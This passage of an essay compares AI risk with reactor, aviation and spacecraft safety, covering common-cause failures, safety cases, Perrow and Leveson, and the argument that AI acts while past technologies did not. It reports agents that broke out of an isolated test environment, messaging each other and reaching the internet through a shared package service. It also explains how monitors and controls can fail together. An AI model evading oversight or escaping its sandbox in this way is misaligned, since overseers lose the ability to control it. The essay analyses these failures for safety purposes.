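For β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about once in 1,000. The shared cause makes the system a thousand times more likely to fail than you would expect from simple multiplication, and adding more barriers of the same kind hardly helps.

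| Barriers | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An Eastern Air Lines jet nearly crashed this way in 1983. It had three engines and could fly on fewer, but mechanics had serviced all three without fitting the rubber seals that kept the oil in. All three engines stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew restarted one just in time to land. American rules for long overwater flights now discourage having one mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine plane, which lowers β without adding a barrier.

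*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they might fail, to see how much their failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

OpenAI's break-ins of July 2026 included a common-cause failure. Its test environment was supposed to keep agents apart from one another and off the internet. But according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both barriers depended on an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used that service to leave each other messages in files and to reach the internet. Nobody has measured what share of AI safeguard failures have a common cause (β), so a developer that multiplies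 the safeguards' failure rates together is assuming that they fail independently.

### Estimating accidents that have not happened

Airlines can count crashes, but a reactor operator cannot wait for enough meltdowns to estimate their frequency. Nuclear engineers therefore developed probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the rates. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail once in 1,000 demands, and staff fail to restore power in time once in ten attempts. Damage to the core by this route then happens with a yearly frequency of

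0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005,

or once in 200,000 years. The analysts add up all such routes.

The first large study of this kind, the American *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), estimated that a single reactor would have one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about one core should have melted at that rate. At least five have, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimate. Counts that include small and experimental reactors are higher.

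This is a rough test, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. Chance could also explain some of the gap. When one accident is expected, three or more happen about 8 percent of the time. Five or more would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time if they were independent, but the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. One tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment, and this shared cause accounts for much of the discrepancy.

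The study was more useful as a ranking of dangers than as a forecast. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break designers had concentrated on. Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, a valve that stuck open and let coolant escape. After the accident, American operators began sharing information about faults much more systematically, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year.

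Risk assessment works when analysts can list most of the important routes to an accident and measure how often the steps along each route occur. AI developers have no such list for a new model, but they can run far more tests than a reactor operator can. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, it passes n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. An agent can make three million short attempts in days, and if none of them fails, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

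The calculation assumes that the attempts resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Even a system that cannot recognise tests can fail when conditions change. Ratti and Zuchowski mention a hypothetical program that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms typical early in the pandemic. As the virus mutated and the symptoms changed, the program's accuracy would fall, but its old test results would not show the decline.

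### Accident reports and safety cases

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had made almost the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential service to which pilots can report such mistakes with limited protection from punishment.

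Airlines can learn from near misses because many crews fly similar aircraft in similar situations, so a fault that almost kills one crew will probably threaten another. AI developers have one advantage because they can install a fix in every copy of a model they run. But they may replace that model within a few months. Lessons about its odd habits may then no longer apply, although a lesson about a gap in a network filter will still be useful.

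*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds those on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. One recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Another calls for "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below set limits before it may go ahead. The opposite arrangement requires a regulator to show that a system is dangerous, which is hard when only the developer knows much about it.

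The usual way to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent cannot cause serious harm outside its test environment", and breaks it into smaller claims about the network, the monitoring and the model's abilities, each supported by evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

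A safety case makes assumptions visible so that other people can challenge them, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone does. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The inquiry also found that a careful analysis would have exposed the danger.

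### OpenAI's safety document

OpenAI began to adopt these methods explicitly in the autumn of 2026. In September, it wrote that every frontier reinforcement learning run should have structured safety documentation before it continues, and described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how it combines its safeguards from training to public release.

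OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with human response. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the company relies on different layers at different stages. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Isolation offers much less protection at that stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

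OpenAI also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It stops the output in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, the models' output also stops. Many nuclear reactors use the same principle. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the power is lost.

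A large team of agents can produce a lot in the 35 seconds between the order to halt and the halt itself. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 17.5 million tokens in that time. Deciding to halt can take much longer than halting. In the September escape, a person began looking at the monitoring alert within three minutes, but a long delay followed that a faster switch would not have removed. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which helps with escapes the monitor is built to recognise.

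The new arrangements still lack an outside authority. OpenAI's own safety advisory group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, but they do not license them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's judgment. Boeing employees, acting for the American regulator, did much of the plane's safety assessment, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which flew no American passengers for about 20 months. Several of the works that Hatz reviews call for a single external body with a clear mandate to audit AI developers or respond to incidents.

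### Perrow and Leveson

Even industries that use all these methods still have accidents, and the two best-known explanations lead to different recommendations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresees or can quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene.

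Three Mile Island was his main example. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' decision was reasonable given what they could see.

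Perrow also warned that safeguards add parts, and therefore new interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, engineers had installed metal plates as a late precaution in case the core melted. In 1966 a plate came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. On Perrow's theory, adding a fifth or sixth layer of safeguards around an AI model could make it less safe if the layers interact. OpenAI's package service, part of a restricted environment, ended up connecting agents that the environment was supposed to separate.

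Matthijs Maas applied this theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), arguing that AI systems often have both of Perrow's properties. That seems right for a large group of agents that share tools and act in seconds. It is less true of a model that drafts a letter, because a person can read the draft and take a day to decide whether to send it. Developers can therefore loosen the coupling by adding delays and approvals, though this gives up some of the speed that makes agents valuable.

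Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that complexity causes accidents but does not think they are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators, rather than of its parts. An accident happens when the system fails to enforce some limit on its behaviour, which is possible even when every part works.

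NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably in an accident in which the sensors and software both worked as specified. In the probable sequence, the lander unfolded its legs during descent, and the movement made the leg sensors signal a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Multiplying the failure rates of the parts would not have predicted this accident, since no part failed.

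Leveson's method starts instead from the outcome that engineers want to prevent. They map who or what controls the system, what information each controller receives, and when an action would be dangerous. Roel Dobbe applies her ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that people cannot judge an AI system's safety without considering the organisation that uses it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from incidents with a model that worked for long periods. The approval system could accept each step even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The company paused the model's internal use, built tests from the incidents and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

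If Perrow is right, developers should avoid building the most tightly coupled AI systems. Under Leveson's theory, developers can build such systems if they can specify what must never happen and design controls that prevent it. Reactor designers can specify this with a fairly short list of physical limits, but nobody has written a complete list for an agent with access to a company's email, money and source code.

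### Reactors, space probes and computer security

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the history of engineering. They argue that superintelligence combines the worst features of nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security, all of which engineers already find hard.

In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Let k be the size of each generation of splits relative to the one before. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached about 1.0006, and the power doubled every two minutes or so. Most neutrons appear immediately, and in that reactor a generation of them took about a thousandth of a second. With only those neutrons, power would have grown each second by a factor of

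1.0006¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8.

The reactor was slow enough to control because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds after fission. The reaction is steady when k is 1. If k rises more than about 0.65 percent above that, the immediate neutrons sustain the growth alone and the reactor runs away.

At Chernobyl, the operators had disabled some safety systems for a test and pulled out nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips entered the core first and briefly increased the reaction. Power surged within seconds and the reactor exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from such cases that AI could also improve itself faster than people can respond, with a narrow margin for error. But the Chicago physicists could calculate how the chain reaction would behave before they started their reactor, while AI developers have no comparable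 theory of when AI research would begin to accelerate out of control.

Chernobyl also shows how officials can fail to recognise an accident, as its managers insisted for hours that the core was intact. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that people struggle to believe in an "unthinkable" disaster even after it has begun, a point highlighted in an essay from Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas. A halt button therefore gives little protection if operators don't believe the alarm that should prompt them to press it.

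Space probes are hard to make reliable for a different reason, because nobody can go and repair them. In 1982 controllers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The command accidentally overwrote the data used to point its antenna at Earth, and they never heard from it again. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would pose a similar problem, since people could practise on weaker systems but would have to succeed on the first one able to overpower them. Yet some probes survive serious faults. After a memory chip failed on Voyager 1 in 2023, engineers 24 billion kilometres away moved the affected software to other parts of its memory. They could do this because Voyager, unlike Viking, could still receive and carry out commands. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether people could still correct or stop a system after it had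 failed.

In computer security, barriers protect less well against an attacker than against random faults. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 demands, a random fault gets past all three once in a million. An attacker who can test the barriers one at a time and keep his progress needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all. Attackers also search for rare failures, so a system isn't safe just because its failures are rare. AI companies already face human attackers, and a capable AI agent could become an attacker too.

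Reviewers disagree about how well the book uses these cases. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's criticism of developers' attitudes incisive, quoting the complaint that their plans are "not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem", but considers the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally that the book is full of examples that do not quite make sense.

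Both sides choose their cases selectively. The optimists cite airliners as they are after decades of crashes taught engineers what to fix, and the industry was able to continue after each crash. The pessimists cite disasters such as Chernobyl, but other reactors of that type ran for decades after engineers changed the rods and the fuel. The Three Mile Island reactor relied on the same chain reaction, but in its accident the containment held and little radiation escaped. Engineering greatly changed how dangerous the same physics was, which supports the optimists. But in these cases people understood the physics and survived their mistakes, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that either would be true of superintelligence.

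OpenAI's incidents provide evidence for both sides. The company treated the July break-ins as a warning and investigated them with the security firm CrowdStrike, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. In July the security response began only after the package service broke down, but in September monitoring detected the escape within minutes, which is the kind of improvement aviation made. However, the September agent got out by a new route less than three months after the first break-in, and OpenAI could repair the gap because the agent had done nothing to prevent the repair.

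## The case that AI acts and past technologies did not

Most comparisons between AI and older technologies rely on a passive-artifact assumption, which is that a technology does nothing unless someone uses it, has no goals of its own and does not respond to efforts to control it. An engineer who repairs a reactor, for example, does not have to consider whether the reactor will interfere with the repair.

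Critics think advanced AI will make this assumption false, and that many lessons from electricity and nuclear weapons will then no longer apply. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI can itself act on the world. The journalist Derek Thompson is more sympathetic to the comparison with electricity, but he writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that history has no precedent for AI if it learns to improve itself, since cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

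### Wiener's checkers player

The argument is much older than today's AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

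His best evidence was a program that played checkers on IBM computers. It rated each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, each with a numerical weight. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights best matched the games that players had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and could not foresee the moves.

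Wiener worried that a machine might act so fast that people would understand its actions only after it had finished, when switching it off would be of little use. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. People who cannot intervene in time, he wrote, had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really want. This argument does not require the machine to be conscious.

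Wiener's bottle factory is a weak example, because a factory can overproduce without a learning machine. The checkers program supports his argument better, although it could act only on a board. He also expected the problem to grow as machines improved. He argued that a slaveholder wants slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

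### Tools and agents

In the 2010s, people who worried about AI debated whether developers could get its benefits without building agents. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, and the user decides. Google Maps, for example, works out the fastest route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought AI would probably develop this way, and that people who warned of dangerous AI had overlooked this possibility.

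Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that year that a user's approval protects people only if the user can understand the plan. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a long plan in an unfamiliar science is harder to judge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that even in software meant as a tool, a powerful enough search for solutions could find ones its designers never intended.

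In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition would push firms from tools towards agents, because a tool works only as fast as the person who approves its suggestions. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, and each step takes the system 5 seconds and a person one minute to approve. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes. With approvals, the job takes more than three and a half hours and occupies an employee for nearly all of that time. Branwen also expected agents to learn better, because they can choose what to try and see what happens.

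Eric Drexler gave the best answer to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies could meet the demand with many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, and would not need one system with broad goals of its own.

Branwen's prediction has held up well. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes AI agents moving into daily use. But many of these agents do limited tasks that a person has set, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a machine with a lifelong goal.

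Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up Wiener's warning about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot that someone sends to fetch coffee cannot fetch it after being switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Russell and three colleagues had analysed the problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine is considering an action worth U to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows U will approve only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never worse than the alternatives:

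E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch to the owner. A machine that is certain U is 10 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if it expects the owner to sometimes press the switch by mistake. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Developers do not build today's language models this way, so the result gives no assurance about them.

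The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the argument to a wide audience in *Nexus* (2024). He calls AI the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A printing press, he argues, cannot choose what to print, and a bomb cannot choose its target. In one of his examples, Facebook had set its algorithms to increase user engagement, and in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017 they promoted posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority, though no employee had picked those posts. Harari's claim is a little too strong, because some torpedoes have steered towards the sound of ships since 1943 and in a sense chose their targets. But those torpedoes followed a fixed rule that engineers had designed, whereas Facebook's engineers could not have predicted which posts their system would promote.

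In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but, like Karnofsky's tool, would not act. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also block an agent's next action if it estimated that the action would cause harm. Bengio evidently regards agency as something developers choose to build. Branwen's objection still applies, because customers will often pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives advice.

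### Four parts of the assumption

A hammer is passive in four separate ways:

1. It does nothing unless someone uses it.
2. It has no goals that persist across situations.
3. It does not respond to attempts to control it.
4. It does not design its successor.

A system has a goal, as the word is used here, to the extent that it keeps working toward the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it experiences anything. Training on long tasks could produce a system that differs from the hammer in all four ways.

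A model completing a task of several hundred steps has to choose most of them without asking anyone. A person still starts the task, but one instruction may cover a week of work, and a timer or another agent can start the next job. As a result, knowing who used the system and for what purpose reveals much less about what it did.

Developers also train a model on thousands of different tasks, which strengthens habits that help with many of them, such as trying again after a failure, gaining access to more information or earning a high score. The model may carry those habits into situations that its training never covered. This still falls short of pursuing a single aim everywhere, since a model normally gets its task from a user and may start a new session with no memory of the last one. Training on long tasks gives less reason to expect failure in this part than in the other three.

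The same training can teach an agent to get around controls. Some obstacles are accidental, like a missing file, and others are deliberate, like a blocked account. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, training favours getting past both. A nuclear reactor responds to control rods according to fixed physical laws, whatever its operators intend, but an agent can read its operators' instructions and error messages and change its plan in response.

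For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, but people decided what to build. Much AI research consists of programming and running experiments, the kind of long tasks that developers train agents to do. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that machine design is intellectual work, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could do it. Even without the runaway improvement that he expected, an agent that writes the next model's training exercises affects how that model behaves.

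### Which comparisons need a passive technology

The comparisons with past technologies rest on different facts, and each needs different parts of the assumption.

| Warranting fact | Does nothing unless used | No persistent goals | Does not respond to control | Does not design its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements set the pace | Needed | – | – | – |
| Copying is cheap | – | – | – | – |
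| Inputs are scarce | – | – | – | Needed for scarcity to last |
| Researchers can restrain themselves | Needed | – | Needed | – |
| Safeguards fail independently | – | Needed | Needed | – |

Easy copying does not depend on any of the four. A one-terabyte file takes the same time to send whether it holds a film or the weights of a capable agent. Today's chip scarcity is also unrelated to passivity, but this limit would weaken faster if AI systems designed successors that need fewer chips to train.

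The argument that AI will spread slowly weakens once AI agents can reorganise a firm without human supervision. It weakens just as much whether or not those agents have persistent goals or resist control.

The biologists' moratorium of 1974 relied on passivity in two ways. When the researchers stopped, their experiments stopped, because bacteria in a freezer do nothing. Later, the researchers could trust their tests on mice because the bacteria had no way of recognising a test and behaving differently. (Bacteria outside the freezer do grow and spread without anyone's help, so biotechnology was never as passive as electricity.)

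AI's ability to act matters most for safeguards, because an agent that searches for a way past every barrier gives them all a shared cause of failure. A persistent goal could make this worse. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, an unwanted goal shared by both copies would defeat both the monitor and the alignment training. Such a goal would be one cause of the overlapping failures that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* looks for among safety techniques. Parts without goals can also fail together, as the three engines of the Eastern Air Lines jet did.

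The claim that AI is an agent is therefore too general to refute a comparison. A critic has to show which part of the assumption is false and that the comparison depends on that part.

### Power and permission

Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they reject the idea that it is an agent that determines its own future. This is partly a recommendation, and a reasonable one, because people can make an AI system more passive. For example, a company can end each session after an hour, withhold passwords or require a signature before money moves.

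Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI's effects depend more on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, than on intelligence. People gain power from their tools, including AI, so they would measure an AI system against people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this definition credits people with every improvement in AI. Its example is chess. Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

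Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people should defer to the machine in chess, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. Their argument is helped by another difference, which is that a chess program can move without anyone's permission, while an agent needs access to a bank account before it can empty it. Greater intelligence does not provide that access unless the agent can steal it or persuade someone to grant it. The more ordinary danger, which Branwen described, is that firms will grant access because it saves them time.

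In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. By control they mean limits on what a system can do that hold even if it does not behave as its developers intended. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more cautious in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that control of agents is not a solved problem and will need new research as agents improve. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

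That second admission matters for the comparison with electricity. The guide had placed AI's benefits and risks at the point where people deploy it. This is roughly true of motors, which do little harm or good in storage, but less true of an agent that can break into another company's systems during a test. Kapoor and Narayanan defend their wider view by pointing out that the agents hid their traces badly, and that the public reacted strongly while the harm was still small.

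### Companies and elephants

Another reply is that AI does act, but that this does not make it unprecedented. In his 2025 essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could and shape people's lives without caring about anyone. He draws on Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, who described markets and organisations as vast distributed computers. Farrell also quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who sees a relentless drive to expand in these systems and chose the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human.

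Companies do badly on all four tests of passivity. They carry on after their founders die, seek profit in one market after another, lobby the officials who regulate them and set up new companies. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the company in 1773, when many MPs owned shares in it. Bringing this artificial actor under control took another 85 years, until the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

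Companies and bureaucracies are imperfect precedents for AI because they act through people, who can refuse an order, go on strike or tell a newspaper. Much of what restrains an institution depends on its staff being able to do these things. Those restraints do not carry over to a group of AI agents, though audits and limits on authority may.

Farrell is more interested in how AI changes relations among people than in whether it will pursue its own aims. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Sahay (2026) summarizes Farrell's view of AI, markets and bureaucracies by comparing each to a compressed image of a complex society, which loses some of the detail. Such an image can mislead the people who rely on it even if it is not an agent.

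Animals also blur the line between tools and agents, since people breed and train them for use, yet they have goals and sometimes resist. Ancient armies used elephants as weapons, which sometimes turned on their own side. The Roman historian Livy reports that Carthaginian drivers carried a mallet and chisel to kill an elephant that ran out of control. This presumably worked because the elephants did not know what the chisel was for. Livy writes that at the battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC, the drivers killed more elephants than the Romans did.

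The law has also dealt with animals, which are property that acts. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal had to pay for the harm it did, however careful the keeper had been. The keeper of a tame animal usually had to pay only if they already knew it was dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and a court could apply that rule without deciding whether an agent is a tool.

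### Models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers to compare AI models with employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he advises companies to treat models as potential insider risks, the term security staff use for people who could do damage with access they already have. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. Companies already know how to limit the damage, by giving each insider an identity, restricting what that person can reach and keeping records.

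Nadella repeated the advice in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a bank does not let an analyst sign for its treasury just because the analyst is brilliant, since ability and authority are separate. By contrast, people do not give a tool like a drill its own identity and audit trail. The advice is sensible, though it also suits Microsoft's business, which includes selling software for managing identities and permissions.

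Restricting access limits the harm that an employee or a model can do, whatever its motives, so the comparison supports strict permissions for AI. But it gives no reason to rely on the other things that keep employees honest, such as wages, reputation and fear of prison. Nadella therefore wants the controls kept outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, and wants an authorised person to be able to stop it mid-task.

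Unlike people, AI models can also be copied, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. A company can have two clerks approve each invoice because the second will often catch what the first missed. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same forgery, in which case the second approval adds almost nothing. Nadella therefore advises companies not to let a model verify its own work or depend on a single model for an important result. Using different models should help, though less than using different clerks if the models learned from much the same text.

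## The case that comparisons raise questions but settle none

Satya Nadella compares AI models with employees, Henry Farrell compares them with markets, and a court could compare them with wild animals. Because there are so many comparisons, some writers conclude that none of them is evidence. They think people can use comparisons to find good questions about AI but need facts about AI to answer them.

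### Objections to "AI is like X"

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made this case in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He regards today's AI systems as fundamentally new, and he distrusts anyone who uses an analogy to argue that AI is nothing new or that it is certain to have a particular effect.

One of his examples is "stochastic parrot", a name that critics gave to language models because they reproduce statistical patterns in text. Barak agrees that developers train them to do this. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was only slightly better at it than a version with 13 billion parameters. Roughly speaking, it gave the correct next token a probability of 17.7 percent instead of 14 percent. Yet it solved 94.2 percent of three-digit subtraction problems, while the smaller version solved 9.2 percent, a jump that the comparison to a parrot gives no reason to expect.

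Barak uses metaphors himself. He thinks human learning is a better model for deep learning than classical statistics is, which suggests that AI models should benefit greatly from starting with easy material, as schoolchildren do. The comparison is a good reason to test this, but it can't predict the result, and when Barak wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of such a benefit.

Another common complaint in arguments about AI risk is that people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee raised in a human home, charming when young and dangerous when grown, could have chosen a golden retriever instead. A kind upbringing can fail, as with the chimpanzee, or work, as with the dog, but neither example shows how likely each outcome is for AI. Estimating that would require collecting all the relevant cases, including those that do not support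 one's argument.

### Fifty-five comparisons

In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI. He groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. Each comparison draws policymakers' attention to different things.

| AI as… | Draws attention to |
|---|---|
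| A product | Product safety rules |
| A black box | Limits on explaining and controlling it |
| An animal | Liability, and perhaps protection from abuse |
| The new electricity | Use across industries, and who gains |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, and proliferation |

The choice of comparison can matter a great deal in court, because judges often decide new cases by their likeness to old ones. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A company might share some of that protection if its chatbot resembles a search engine, but might have to pay for the chatbot's false statements if the chatbot is more like an author. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, while others compared them to an inspector who measures pictures without keeping copies.

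The effect of such wording on public opinion is easy to exaggerate. Maas cites a 2011 study in which most people favoured tough policing whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", though support was higher in the "beast" group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on 815 people in the United States. Some read passages that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others read the same material in neutral wording. The wording made little or no difference to their views on subjects such as jobs and human control.

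A separate group read warnings about AI catastrophe, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. The experiment cannot show how much the nuclear comparison contributed. It also measured opinions right after a single reading, so a phrase people hear for years could still have an effect.

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) argues that broad comparisons mislead policymakers because nobody says which property they depend on. The printing press inevitably made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect reformers. Someone who calls AI a new printing press could be predicting either kind of effect.

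Their own comparison is between language models and library catalogues. A catalogue points to a source, while a language model blends many sources before it answers, so readers lose track of where a claim came from. The comparison makes this loss easy to notice, but anyone who understood language models could have discovered it without thinking about catalogues.

### How the Earth drops out

Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon shows how completely the familiar case can drop out. A lunar peak first lights up when a ray of sunlight grazes the moon at the boundary between light and dark and continues in a straight line to the peak. At the boundary, the ray is at a right angle to the moon's radius. If R is the radius, d the distance from the boundary to the peak and h the peak's height, Pythagoras' theorem gives

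(R + h)² = R² + d².

Galileo took the moon's diameter to be 2,000 miles, and he saw points light up a twentieth of that, or 100 miles, beyond the boundary. So

h = √(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000 ≈ 5 miles.

Galileo rounded down and reported a height of more than four miles. His calculation didn't use the height of any mountain on Earth. In *Analogy*, an early draft of his account, Norton (2011) quotes the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who advised people never to be satisfied with an analogy but to look for the general laws behind it. Once Galileo had such a law, that light travels in straight lines, he no longer needed the comparison with Earth.

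Davies and Russell point out in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987) that if everything with property P also has property Q, showing that the target of an analogy has P is enough to establish that it has Q, so looking at the source is redundant.

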